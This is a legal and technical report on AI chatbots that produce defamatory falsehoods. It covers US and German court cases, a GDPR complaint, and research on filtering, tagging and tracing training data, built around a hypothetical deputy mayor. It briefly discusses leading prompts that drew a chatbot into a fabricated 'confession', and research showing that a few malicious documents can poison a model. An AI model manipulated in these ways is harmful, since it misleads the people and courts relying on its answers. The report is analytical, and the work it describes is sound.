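The court counted the warnings in OpenAI's favor twice, as a reason not to take the answer as fact and as evidence of care. But Walters would have lost even without them, because he could not show any damage. The finding that the answer could not be taken as fact also concerned an unusual reader, a journalist who had seen several warnings and did not believe what he read. Someone who asks one question about Orrevik, misses a line of small print and believes the answer is in a very different position.

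According to a commentary from AEI, an American think tank, the decision encourages companies to warn users and work on reducing errors. That seems right for negligence, which depends on whether a company took reasonable care. The actual malice standard gives a company less reason to look for errors, because it depends on what its staff knew or suspected.

### Starbuck v. Google

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 AI answers that accused him of crimes and other misconduct. He says they appeared between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Google doesn't contend that any of them is true. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the suit.

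At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether the claimant could possibly win. The ruling therefore doesn't establish what Google did. It also doesn't establish that an AI's answer can be defamatory, because Google accepted this for the purposes of its motion.

In his defamation suit against Google, Starbuck uses answers from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, as evidence that Google knew of the problem before it merged Bard into Gemini. He complained publicly about those answers in 2023 but is not suing over them, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as one about Bard. The article also reports that he had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot and dropped the case, so that suit gives no guidance on the law.

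Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the answers. Adams found that Starbuck's description of two people who had approached him about similar claims was enough for now. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that these two would eventually have to give evidence and that this could be a problem. Google also cited the Walters decision to argue that a reader must have believed the statement. Adams answered that Delaware has no such rule and requires only that a reader *would* understand the statement as defamatory.

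Google's warnings did not help it at this stage, because Starbuck had not mentioned them in his complaint and Adams would not rely on Google's own description of them. She wanted evidence of how they were worded, how prominent they were and whether people who asked about Starbuck had seen them. Cason had such evidence in the Georgia case.

Google also accused Starbuck of deliberately misusing its tools to make them "hallucinate", Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters. Starbuck's lawyer, Krista Baughman, called this "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming". The record of his prompts would help to decide who is right. Answers to a plain request for his biography would be much more damaging to Google than answers to leading questions, which would be weak evidence of what other users received.

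### Can a chatbot give evidence against its maker?

Two of Starbuck's allegations rest on answers from Google's AI. According to those answers, the AI had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users, which would help to prove publication. The answers also described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, which would help to prove malice.

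Google objected that Starbuck can't say the AI habitually produces falsehoods about him and then rely on its answers when they suit him. It also argued that manipulative prompts had produced the AI's supposed confession of bias. Adams replied that she could dismiss the allegations only by drawing conclusions in Google's favour. She wrote that it was at least possible that the AI tracks its users and can examine its own programming. She called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational" but left it to be tested against evidence.

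Google has the better argument about how reliable these answers are. The model's training ended before the conversations in question, so its weights can't contain a count of the users in them. It could have had access to that number only if Google had connected it to the relevant logs. The precision of 2,843,917 isn't evidence of accuracy, since models often produce a specific detail when a question calls for one. The model also had no direct access to what executives intended, and a question that assumes a hidden bias makes an answer describing one more likely.

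If the allegations are true, there should be better evidence in Google's logs, which could show how many people received the false answers, and in its internal messages, which could show what employees knew. Starbuck can ask for both now that the case is going ahead. He can also argue malice without relying on the AI's account of itself, because he had written to Google's legal department before the first of the 22 answers.

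### Keene v. Google and other American suits

James Keene is suing in federal court in Illinois over Google's AI Overviews, which allegedly confused him with a prisoner serving a life sentence. In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case continue, Bot Mutiny reports. Because Keene is a limited public figure, someone who is public only in connection with a particular matter, he has to prove actual malice.

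Google argued in a brief that ordinary users would not believe its Overviews conveyed facts, given the attached disclaimers, according to *Google* (Mealey's, 2026). It cited a notice that AI "may include mistakes" and described the Overviews as starting points for research. Durkin found that the parties disputed whether a notice had appeared, so the argument did not end the case.

In Keene's amended complaint of 14 October, his lawyers left out one exhibit that the court had dismissed. They ask for at least $2.5 million on the first page and for "$250.000.000" later, without explaining the difference. Google had not responded when Bot Mutiny described the filing the next day.

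Other suits have produced even less case law. Reason reports that a Utah man, in *Murray v. Alphabet*, says an Overview invented allegations of sex crimes against him. Reason's *Large Libel Models* page also lists a business's AI libel suit that a federal court sent back to Minnesota state court after Google missed a deadline. That decision was procedural and did not address whether the AI had defamed anyone.

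### The Munich injunction

In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich considered the Overviews that had confused the publisher Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary with unrelated businesses. On 28 May 2026, the court granted a preliminary injunction against most of the disputed statements, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Google told reporters it would appeal, according to Security Management.

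The publishers had an easier task than Starbuck and Keene because they asked only for an order to stop, which German law allows without any fault by the defendant. The main dispute was whether the Overviews were Google's own statements or other people's. In Germany, a search engine that merely links to other people's false claims normally has to act only after somebody reports an obvious violation, and Google argued that the same rule should apply to its Overviews.

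The court disagreed. The Overviews answered the question with "yes", organized the accusations in their own way and added advice on what to do. More importantly, they contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The court treated the text as Google's own because Google had introduced the AI and alone controlled its algorithms. It also noted that people can use a search engine without Overviews, and that the publishers could hardly sue the linked websites over claims those sites had never made. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as "ordinary enough" but the theory of liability as unusual. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* says the reasoning removed a protection Google had held in Germany since the early 2000s.

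Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that a speaker remains responsible for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, because many people read only the headline. The judges added that Overviews would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

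The Munich decision doesn't necessarily conflict with the one in Georgia. The Munich judges noted that the Overview gave no indication that it might be unreliable. In the Georgia case, Riehl had seen repeated warnings. It is unclear how the Munich judges would have treated a prominent warning, but their point about usefulness would still count against Google.

The court also put the burden of proof on Google for the factual claims that seriously damaged the publishers' reputation. Google submitted complaints from customer review sites, but the court wanted evidence that the claims were true, not just that unknown people had made them. The publishers had the burden of disproving a milder claim, that they worked with a particular collection firm, and lost on that point because they had not shown it was false.

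The court accepted that Google can in principle rely on freedom of expression, but gave that freedom less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's convictions. Security Management overstates the ruling when it reports that the court gave AI statements no free speech protection.

### Complaints about inaccurate data

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects only individuals, so the Munich publishers could not use it. Individuals can use it to challenge false statements without meeting several requirements of defamation law. Article 5(1)(d) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay.

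Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. *Complaint* (2025), which the Vienna privacy organisation noyb filed on his behalf, alleges that the answer falsely described him as a convicted murderer. The answer also included correct details, such as his home town and the number of his sons. noyb asked the Norwegian data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and finetune its model. It also asked for temporary limits on the use of Holmen's data and suggested a fine.

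The complaint doesn't identify anyone besides Holmen who received the answer. He feared what would happen if it reached his community, but the lack of another reader would be a serious weakness in a defamation suit. His complaint about accuracy doesn't require publication or proof of malice.

OpenAI tells users that its output may not accurately reflect real people, and noyb treats this warning as an admission that the company can't comply with the GDPR's accuracy rule. A lawyer quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* argues that "a tiny disclaimer" is not enough when users have a right to correction. The same article puts the maximum penalty for GDPR breaches at 4 percent of global annual turnover.

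noyb had filed an earlier complaint in 2024 about a wrong date of birth. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. In Holmen's case, ChatGPT stopped giving the false story after it gained web search. That may reduce the practical harm, but it doesn't answer whether OpenAI broke the rule when it produced the story, or whether a model may keep a false association that search usually covers up.

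No authority has answered these questions for Holmen. noyb argued that Norway should handle the complaint because OpenAI's Dublin office had no real power over the model, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission had taken over as lead authority by June 2025. noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026, twenty months after filing it.

### Warnings to users and labels on training text

A warning to users can affect liability because it reaches the person who reads the accusation. It may change how a reasonable reader understands the answer, and it may show that the company took care. A label on training text does neither by itself. If a chatbot repeats the satirical item about Orrevik without the word "satire", the stranger sees a plain statement that she sold the lighthouse. The satirist could defend the original item as an obvious joke, but the chatbot's answer lacks the signs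 that defence depends on.

These cases have also offered little opportunity to test whether labels on training text matter. The AI apparently made up the claims that Walters, Starbuck and Murray complain about, and if so, there was no labelled original. The Munich court compared the Overviews with the linked pages, so it did not need to ask what was in the training data. A claimant who suspects that a model absorbed a joke would first have to find the joke in the training data, which companies seldom disclose.

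Even if Orrevik found the item, the heading would be weak evidence of actual malice, because software collected and processed the text and probably no employee read it. Adams's opinion requires the claimant eventually to prove what the responsible people knew, and one word among trillions of tokens doesn't show that any of them knew about it.

The label could matter more in a negligence case, and it could help either side. A company might argue that it took reasonable care by training on text that marked satire as satire. A private claimant could respond with the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, in which models absorbed plausible claims despite explicit warnings. Cason measured care against the standards of a particular community, so industry practice would probably matter. If most developers began to remove or mark satire about real people, a company that did neither would find it harder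 to argue that it was careful. No court in these cases has had to decide how such labels affect negligence.

### How a complaint changes the question of fault

A company can plausibly claim that it did not know about one false answer among billions, but that claim is harder to maintain once the injured person has written to the company about it.

| Case | What the claimant did | Legal effect so far | Source |
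|---|---|---|---|
| Walters | Did not ask for a correction or retraction | Ruled out punitive damages | ABA Journal |
| Starbuck | Posted to Google on X in 2023 and 2024; sent letters that reached its legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025 | Supported the allegation of malice | Adams |
| Keene | Says he complained on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error" | No ruling yet on the amended complaint | Bot Mutiny |
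| Verlagshaus24 | Sent a lawyer's letter and used Google's online form in February 2026 | Met any duty to notify Google first | LG München I |

Google argued in Starbuck's case that he had not disclosed what his letters said, that they went to lawyers rather than the engineers in charge, and that he had not explained how Google could fix the problem. Adams thought it possible that the letters named the same accusations and reached the responsible staff, who then did nothing, but Starbuck will still have to prove this.

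In the Munich case, Google first replied that it could not process complaints sent to the email address used. Eight days after the lawyer's letter, a search still produced a similar Overview. Later versions told users not to confuse the publisher with the other business, which suggests that Google could correct the error. The court did not decide whether Google's duty to check begins only with a complaint, because the publishers had complained and Google could have compared the Overview with its sources. An injunction was still needed after the text improved, because Google had made no binding promise and could not rule out a repeat.

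A complaint may prove different things depending on how the false statement arose. A model that confabulates can produce a different accusation each time, so a complaint about one gives the company only a general warning about the next. A false claim absorbed in training tends to recur in much the same form, and so does a retrieval error while the misleading page stays online. Someone who reports either error therefore identifies the specific statement the company needs to stop.

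This could also make the label on the original text legally useful. If Orrevik sends the company the satirical item with its heading, and a responsible employee reads it, that employee knows what the claim is and that it began as a joke. If the company then does nothing and the chatbot repeats the story, Orrevik has much better evidence of reckless disregard than if the heading had only been in the training data, where no one had read it.

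## Can developers solve the problem by filtering or tagging the data?

Orrevik can complain to a company only after its chatbot has told somebody that she sold the lighthouse. Developers could act earlier, when they prepare the training data. They could filter out satire and real person fiction, tag every text with its source, add true documents about the people concerned, or train the model to store what it learns from satire in weights they can switch off.

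The evidence is strongest for filtering, but it comes from biology, where unwanted text is much easier to recognise. The main studies of tagging measured learning efficiency and scores on general tests, not whether models absorb false claims about people. Confining satire to separate weights looks promising, though researchers have tested the method on languages and school subjects, not on satire.

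### What filtering has achieved in biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons by filtering the training data in up to two stages. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software then searched the whole training set and kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92 percent of the pretraining documents.
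2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which to remove. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped this stage and removed everything the word search had flagged, 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents.

The classifier used less than 1 percent as much compute as training. When the filtered models had to rate each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject, but their scores on unrelated tests did not fall. They also strongly resisted being taught the subject afterwards with 300 million tokens of finetuning.

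A perfect filter would prevent a model from absorbing a joke, because the model would never read it during training. The filter wouldn't prevent retrieval errors, because a chatbot could still fetch the lighthouse story from the web. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, models trained on filtered data used it without difficulty.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues cite other experiments in which filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer. They suspect that filters can remove precise knowledge because it comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency from almost any text. By this reasoning, a filter could keep a model from learning that Orrevik sold the lighthouse, but not from learning that people expect local politicians to dodge parking fines.

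### Finding the satire

A word like "pathogen" is a good sign that a document is about biology. Satirical news imitates real news, so it has no such vocabulary, and a filter for satire would depend much more on its classifier.

Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2025), in *WISE*, trained ten small language models to separate satire from fake news, using 20,000 titles of Reddit posts. The best model classified 87.58 percent of titles correctly. The test was hard because the titles averaged only 83 characters and the posts in both groups were misleading or untrue. A classifier that reads whole articles and compares satire with ordinary news should do better.

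Newer and larger models also perform poorly on very short texts. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single sentences from Romanian satirical and ordinary news, with some words translated into another language. Without special training, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 68.1 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini 69.5 percent on macro F1, a measure that counts both classes equally. Finetuning brought Gemma to 72.6 percent on sentences checked by human annotators.

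Smădu and colleagues replaced all names with neutral tags so that a model couldn't learn to treat a particular politician's name as a sign of satire. A filter trained on text with the names left in might learn to do this, and remove accurate reports about the people satirists mock most. Smădu and colleagues also cite a 2019 study whose satire detectors had learned to recognise the publication instead of the satire. Such a detector would remove the satirical site's copy of the lighthouse item but keep a copy posted in a forum, which is more likely to have lost its label.

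Even a good classifier makes many mistakes when the texts it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training set has a billion documents and one in a thousand, or a million in total, is satire or fiction about a real person.

| Classifier | Target documents missed | Other documents removed | Share of removed documents that were targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 12.4% of the time on both kinds | 124,000 | 124 million | 0.7% |
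| Catches 98% of targets, wrongly flags 1% of the rest | 20,000 | 10 million | 9% |
| Catches 98% of targets, 44% of flagged documents are targets | 20,000 | 1.2 million | 44% |

The top row uses the best accuracy from Chhetri and colleagues and assumes that the errors are evenly divided. With that classifier, the developer would lose an eighth of the training set. The bottom row uses figures that *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives for the biology classifier of O'Brien and colleagues. To match those figures on targets this rare, a satire classifier could wrongly flag only about one ordinary document in 800.

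A classifier is most likely to miss satire that reads like news. A language model is probably also most likely to learn such satire as fact, so the texts a filter misses are likely to be more harmful than the ones it catches. Shilov and colleagues also cite evidence that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If this holds for jokes, the same 20,000 missed documents will do as much harm in a bigger training set, so larger models will need more accurate filters.

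### Finding fiction about real people

Existing tools for sorting web text are of limited use for finding real person fiction. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a web corpus whose builders ran a text-type classifier with 25 classes over all its single-language data. The classifier put 18.1 percent of the English documents in the "narrative" class. But Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, who trained models on the corpus, report in *Register Always Matters* (2025) that this class covers news and blogs. They count about 545 billion tokens of narrative and 404 billion of news.

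*Organize the Web* (2025) sorts pages by topic and by format, with 24 categories of each, so that developers can use more or less of any category. Neither label shows whether the people in a story exist. A filter for real person fiction would need to detect fiction and then look for real names in it. The Norwegian classifier told fiction from non-fiction with 98 percent accuracy, which suggests that the first step is feasible, at least for books. The second step would also flag historical novels about Napoleon and any invented character who shares a name with a living person.

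Removing whole websites takes less work. A short list of addresses would exclude the best-known satirical sites and fan fiction archives. But it would also exclude many stories about invented characters, who can't be defamed, and it would miss every copy on another site. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* found that narrative features vary widely within each source and concluded that choosing data by source is too coarse. It is probably also too coarse for fiction scattered across blogs and forums.

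### What the model loses

Myntti and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on one type of text at a time. A model trained on the unfiltered mix beat all of them. Narrative text helped on questions about social situations but left the model weak on science. News alone gave surprisingly poor results. Combining the best types improved performance substantially, so removing some kinds of text doesn't necessarily make a model worse.

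These experiments can't show what would happen if a developer removed only fiction. They also tested knowledge and reasoning, not writing. Myntti and colleagues make this point about models trained on song lyrics, which scored badly on tests that didn't involve writing poetry. A model trained without satire might likewise keep its test scores but become worse at writing or recognising satire.

Recognising satire matters for Orrevik because a chatbot may still retrieve the lighthouse joke when answering a question, even if the joke was filtered out of its training data. A model trained on little satire may be more likely to treat the joke as news. Filtering could therefore reduce absorption but increase retrieval errors, which are already the best-documented kind.

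As a compromise, developers could keep the satire but replace the real names in it with invented ones. The model could then learn what satire looks like without learning a claim about Orrevik. Developers would still have to find the satire first, and it is often clear which president a joke is about even without the name.

### Putting the source before the text

Tagging avoids these losses because it removes no text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each training document's web address before its text. They give the example of Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. The web contains both biographies of him and a meme, "Tim doesn't cook anymore", and ordinary training processes them in the same way. The address could help a model distinguish the joke from the facts.

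1. For the first 90 percent of training, each document follows the name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org. The loss covers only the document, so the model can use the address but doesn't have to predict it.
2. For the last 10 percent, the documents appear without addresses, so that the model learns to work without them. A model that never had this phase averaged 50.3 percent on ten general tests, compared with 55.7 percent after ordinary training.

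A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with both phases averaged 56.7 percent after 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score.

Using web addresses as labels avoids several of the ways a text can lose its label. Most web crawls already record addresses, so they survive when software strips the banner from a page. The address also comes before the claims, where a label seems to work best, and developers can repeat it when they split a long story into pieces. But an address is only a rough guide to whether a text is satire. A parody account and a real politician can post on the same social network, and a copied joke carries the address of the site that copied it. Full addresses sometimes contain an account name, but in the tests they did about as well as website names alone.

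The model doesn't need to understand the addresses, since the average score stayed at 56.7 percent when Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string. This fits the earlier evidence that models can learn which of two meaningless tags to trust. Gao and colleagues suggest that the addresses group related documents. The model may then learn more from the useful groups, or it may better organise what it learns. Only the first explanation gives much reason to expect the model to learn less from satire.

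Of their tests, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring false beliefs, because it checks whether models repeat common falsehoods. The score rose from 35.2 to 38.5 percent with addresses. However, the ordinary model trained on more text scored 37.8 percent, each result comes from a single training run, and the test doesn't cover jokes about a particular person.

The last phase of training could also undo some of the protection, because any satire in it appears without an address. In the toy model, unlabelled satire directly raises the general expectation *w*. Developers could leave known satirical sites out of this phase, which would be much less drastic than removing them from the whole training set.

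Web addresses can also help when the model is in use. When Gao and colleagues put a trivia site's address before the questions on one test of common knowledge, the model scored 7.3 points higher than it did with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting with Wikipedia's address also made the model several times less likely to produce toxic text. A developer could try the same with questions about people, so that the model answers as an encyclopedia would. Whether this keeps the lighthouse story out of the answers depends on how closely training has tied the story to satirical sites.

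### When tags do not help

Later experiments were less favourable. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared three kinds of tag, which were full web addresses, educational quality scores, and the topic and format categories from *Organize the Web*. Only the addresses sped up training. A model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only when the test prompts contained five worked examples. Without examples, adding addresses made almost no difference to test scores.

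Adding quality scores to the addresses removed the benefit. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the gains that Gao and colleagues reported, perhaps because they used different data, models and test software. The two groups also got different results for topics. Gao and colleagues found topics nearly as useful as addresses, but they used short descriptions written for each document, such as "technology leader biography", while Fan and colleagues used fixed categories.

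A bare "satire" tag is more like a fixed category, so it may not speed up training. That would hardly matter to Orrevik, who needs the model to keep the joke separate from fact. Fan and colleagues found that topic and format tags didn't speed up learning but effectively steered what a model writes. This is some evidence that models connect such tags with the text that follows them.

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) used an artificial language to study how much prompt length matters. Each sentence followed one of 32 combinations of grammar rules, determined by five either-or choices. For some models, half of the training sentences had tags that revealed one, three or all five choices. The researchers then gave each model the untagged start of a sentence and checked whether it could finish the sentence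 grammatically.

| Choices revealed by tags in training | Correct after 5 tokens | Correct after 10 tokens | Correct after 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Detailed tags made the models much worse when the prompt was only a few tokens long. Probes suggest this happened because these models could not infer which rules applied from a short prompt, while the model trained without tags could. With longer prompts, most of the difference disappeared.

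Questions about people tend to be short, and a short question such as "What happened to the Port Ennick lighthouse?" gives a model little sign of whether to answer from a council report or a joke. A model that relied on tags in training might be worse at working this out. However, chatbots usually receive standing instructions with the question, which could supply the missing context. A test on an artificial grammar also can't show which answer the model would give, because the grammar's sentences are neither true nor false.

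None of these three studies measured whether models absorb a text's claims. The closest evidence still comes from Slocum and colleagues, whose models absorbed false claims even though a tag preceded every synthetic document. Their synthetic training data included no true documents about the same claims, whereas a large web corpus has at least some for well-known people. Tags may therefore work better for well-known people, such as a president, than for lesser-known ones, such as a deputy mayor.

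### Adding documents that state the truth

Developers could supply the missing contrast themselves by adding unlabelled documents, which in Orrevik's case would say that Port Ennick owns its lighthouse and pays for the repairs. The documents should state the true situation directly, because a denial such as "Orrevik did not sell the lighthouse" repeats most of the accusation and works only if the model handles "not" correctly.

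Writing the documents is cheap. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for 40,000 of them, or a fifth of a cent each. In the toy model, keeping the general expectation unchanged at first took about 55 true documents for every satirical one. At that price, the true documents would cost 11 cents per satirical text, or $110,000 for a million. Even if real training needed ten times as many, a large company could afford them.

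Finding out the truth takes much more work. A language model can generate 55 documents about the lighthouse in seconds, but its training data may not include who owns the building. If the documents name the wrong owner, the developer will have replaced a labelled joke with unlabelled misinformation. Somebody would have to check every claim against local records, and private matters such as parking fines may have no public record.

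The corrected posts in the bushfire experiment give some support to the idea of adding contrast documents. But those posts replaced the misleading ones, while contrast documents would have to counteract satire that stays in the training data.

O'Brien and colleagues tried something like the reverse, adding false information to the training data on purpose. They had a language model rewrite biology papers to include falsehoods, hoping this would make dangerous facts harder to learn than filtering alone did. The rewritten papers brought no clear benefit over filtering, and often raised scores on the questions they were meant to make harder. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess better on the tests. They also think the falsehoods didn't form one coherent account because each paper was rewritten separately.

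True documents about Orrevik might avoid that second problem, because accurate accounts of the same event agree with each other. The first matters for measurement, because extra documents about Orrevik and her lighthouse could make the model more likely to mention them together. A test should therefore check what the model says about the sale as well as whether it can pick the right answer from a list.

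### Keeping satire in separate weights

Gradient routing controls where in the network the model learns from a text, without changing the text. The method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) blocks or reduces some weight updates depending on the text, so that chosen data mainly affects a chosen part of the network. Developers can switch that part off after training.

Shilov and colleagues developed a version that allows for uncertain labels. Applied to satire, it would work as follows.

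1. The developer reserves a small part of the network for satire.
2. Texts that are clearly satire change only the reserved weights.
3. Texts that are clearly something else train the model with the reserved part switched off, so that the rest learns to work without it.
4. Uncertain texts train the whole network in the usual way.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

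The uncertain texts do less damage with reserved weights than with a filter. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine the Spanish to the reserved weights. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, which is 0.7 percent of the unlabelled text. Once the labelled Spanish had trained the reserved weights, the unlabelled Spanish mostly changed those same weights. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

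In a more realistic test, they tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of other knowledge, the model retained less biology than with either of two filters. The method made training about 5 or 6 percent less efficient. The largest of these models had 254 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method in models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module to the network for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and any combination of modules could be switched off after a single training run.

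They also tested an 800-million-parameter model with half the labels missing. They measured removal by the share of ordinary training that would give the same performance on the removed subject, so a lower number means better removal. The modules scored 0.60 and filtering scored 0.85. Since satire classifiers miss a lot of satire, this is the most encouraging result for satire in either study.

Satire will probably be harder to confine than Spanish or virology, which have their own vocabulary. An article about Orrevik's lighthouse uses the same words and names whether it is a joke or a report, so what the model learns from an unlabelled joke may not end up in the reserved weights. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when the unwanted material overlaps with the rest. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns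 a model into a chatbot.

Their measure also can't show whether a single claim has leaked, because it is based on how well the model predicts whole documents. In their main experiment, half of the batches on each special subject also changed the shared weights, so a model could become much worse at predicting satire in general and still retain one popular joke. Testing for this would require asking the model about particular claims with the module switched off.

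If the method does work for satire, the developer can still make some use of the satire. A chatbot could switch the module on when someone asks for a parody and off when someone asks for a biography. With the module off, though, it couldn't explain the rumour to a resident who has heard it. To answer the resident, the system would have to detect that the module was needed before it had the information that the rumour came from satire.

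## Can a false claim be traced to its source and removed?

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot who Tamsin Orrevik is. It answers that she is deputy mayor of Port Ennick and sold the town's lighthouse to pay a parking fine. The resident shows Orrevik the answer, and she complains to the company. Its staff have to reproduce the answer, work out how the chatbot produced it, find the source, correct the error and test the correction. Orrevik can reproduce the answer and check any links herself, but the later steps mostly require access to the model and its training data.

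### Reproducing the answer

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so one failed attempt to reproduce the answer proves little. If a share r of answers contains the claim, the chance that n new conversations all miss it is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If a claim appears in one out of 20 answers on average, the chance of never seeing it falls to about 5 percent after 59 conversations. The staff should use the resident's exact question, because a leading question can itself produce an accusation, and record the date, the model version and every link.

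Suppose they ask 60 times with web search on and 60 times with it off. The lighthouse story appears in 41 answers with search and 22 without, and it always includes the parking fine. Confabulation is unlikely, because guesses would rarely repeat the same odd detail. The 22 answers without search point to absorption, and the higher number with search suggests a retrieval error as well. The complaint would then have two causes, and fixing one would leave the other.

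### Checking the links

With search on, the answers link to a web page, which the staff have to open because it may not support the claim. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and split the AI Overviews they got into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0 percent of the claims. They conflicted with 4.1 percent and did not address another 7.0 percent, at least in the text the researchers' software could retrieve. A source's credibility had little to do with how faithfully the Overview reported it, so choosing more credible sources would not solve the problem.

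In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked web addresses cited by ten models and research agents, all now outdated. Between 5 and 18 percent of the addresses did not open. Between 3 and 13 percent also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and probably never existed, which suggests that the model made them up. If a dead link does have an archived copy, the system more likely retrieved a real page. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking whether links work, fewer than 1 percent of the addresses in their final answers were confirmed as broken. The tool does not check whether a page supports the claim.

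When a system uses several AI agents to write a long report, errors can arise in more places. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced 84.7 percent of the errors in reports by one such system, Nvidia's AI-Q, to the main agent that coordinates the others. Most of that agent's errors concerned citations. One agent could correctly note that the lighthouse item is satire, and the main agent could still leave the note out of the report.

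In Orrevik's case, the link leads to a forum post where someone copied the joke without its heading. That explains the retrieval error, but not the 22 answers the chatbot gave with search off.

### Searching the training data

The staff can look for a source for those answers by searching the training data for the chatbot's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for three OLMo models, whose training data is open. For the largest of them, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds per answer.

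1. The tool finds the longest runs of words in the answer that also occur, word for word, in the training data. This is fast because an index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so the tool can look up a run much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.
2. It keeps the most unusual runs. For each run, it multiplies together how common each token is in the whole training set, and it keeps the runs with the smallest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
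3. It retrieves up to ten passages for each run and ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and answer.

A run of words such as "the Port Ennick lighthouse to pay a parking fine" would score as very unusual because it is long and contains a rare name. The tool should therefore find the satirical item if it is in the data.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer. In one of their examples, a model wrote a Tolkien-style story that included "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same words in fan fiction about Hobbits. The model could have learned such an ordinary sentence from many other texts. In Orrevik's case, a council report that mentions "the Port Ennick lighthouse" would also match part of the answer, even though the report contradicts the claim.

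The lack of a match also proves little, because the model may have learned the story from a version in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source, because every changed name breaks a run of matching tokens. A joke that people retell in their own words poses the same problem.

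When a model's training data is not public, only the developer can run this search. Orrevik could look for the joke in a public web crawl, but finding it there would show only that the developer could have trained on it.

### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how an output would change if a given document had been absent from training. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

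influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document, such as the satirical item, and z′ is the answer under investigation. L is the loss, and ∇L is its gradient.

- ∇L(z) shows which changes to the weights the document called for in training.
- ∇L(z′) shows which changes to the weights would make the answer more or less likely.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives less importance to changes that the rest of the training data strongly resists.

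A large positive result means that the model would assign the answer a lower probability if it had been trained without the document. Leaving out H⁻¹ gives the product of gradients that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used to compare definitions with questions.

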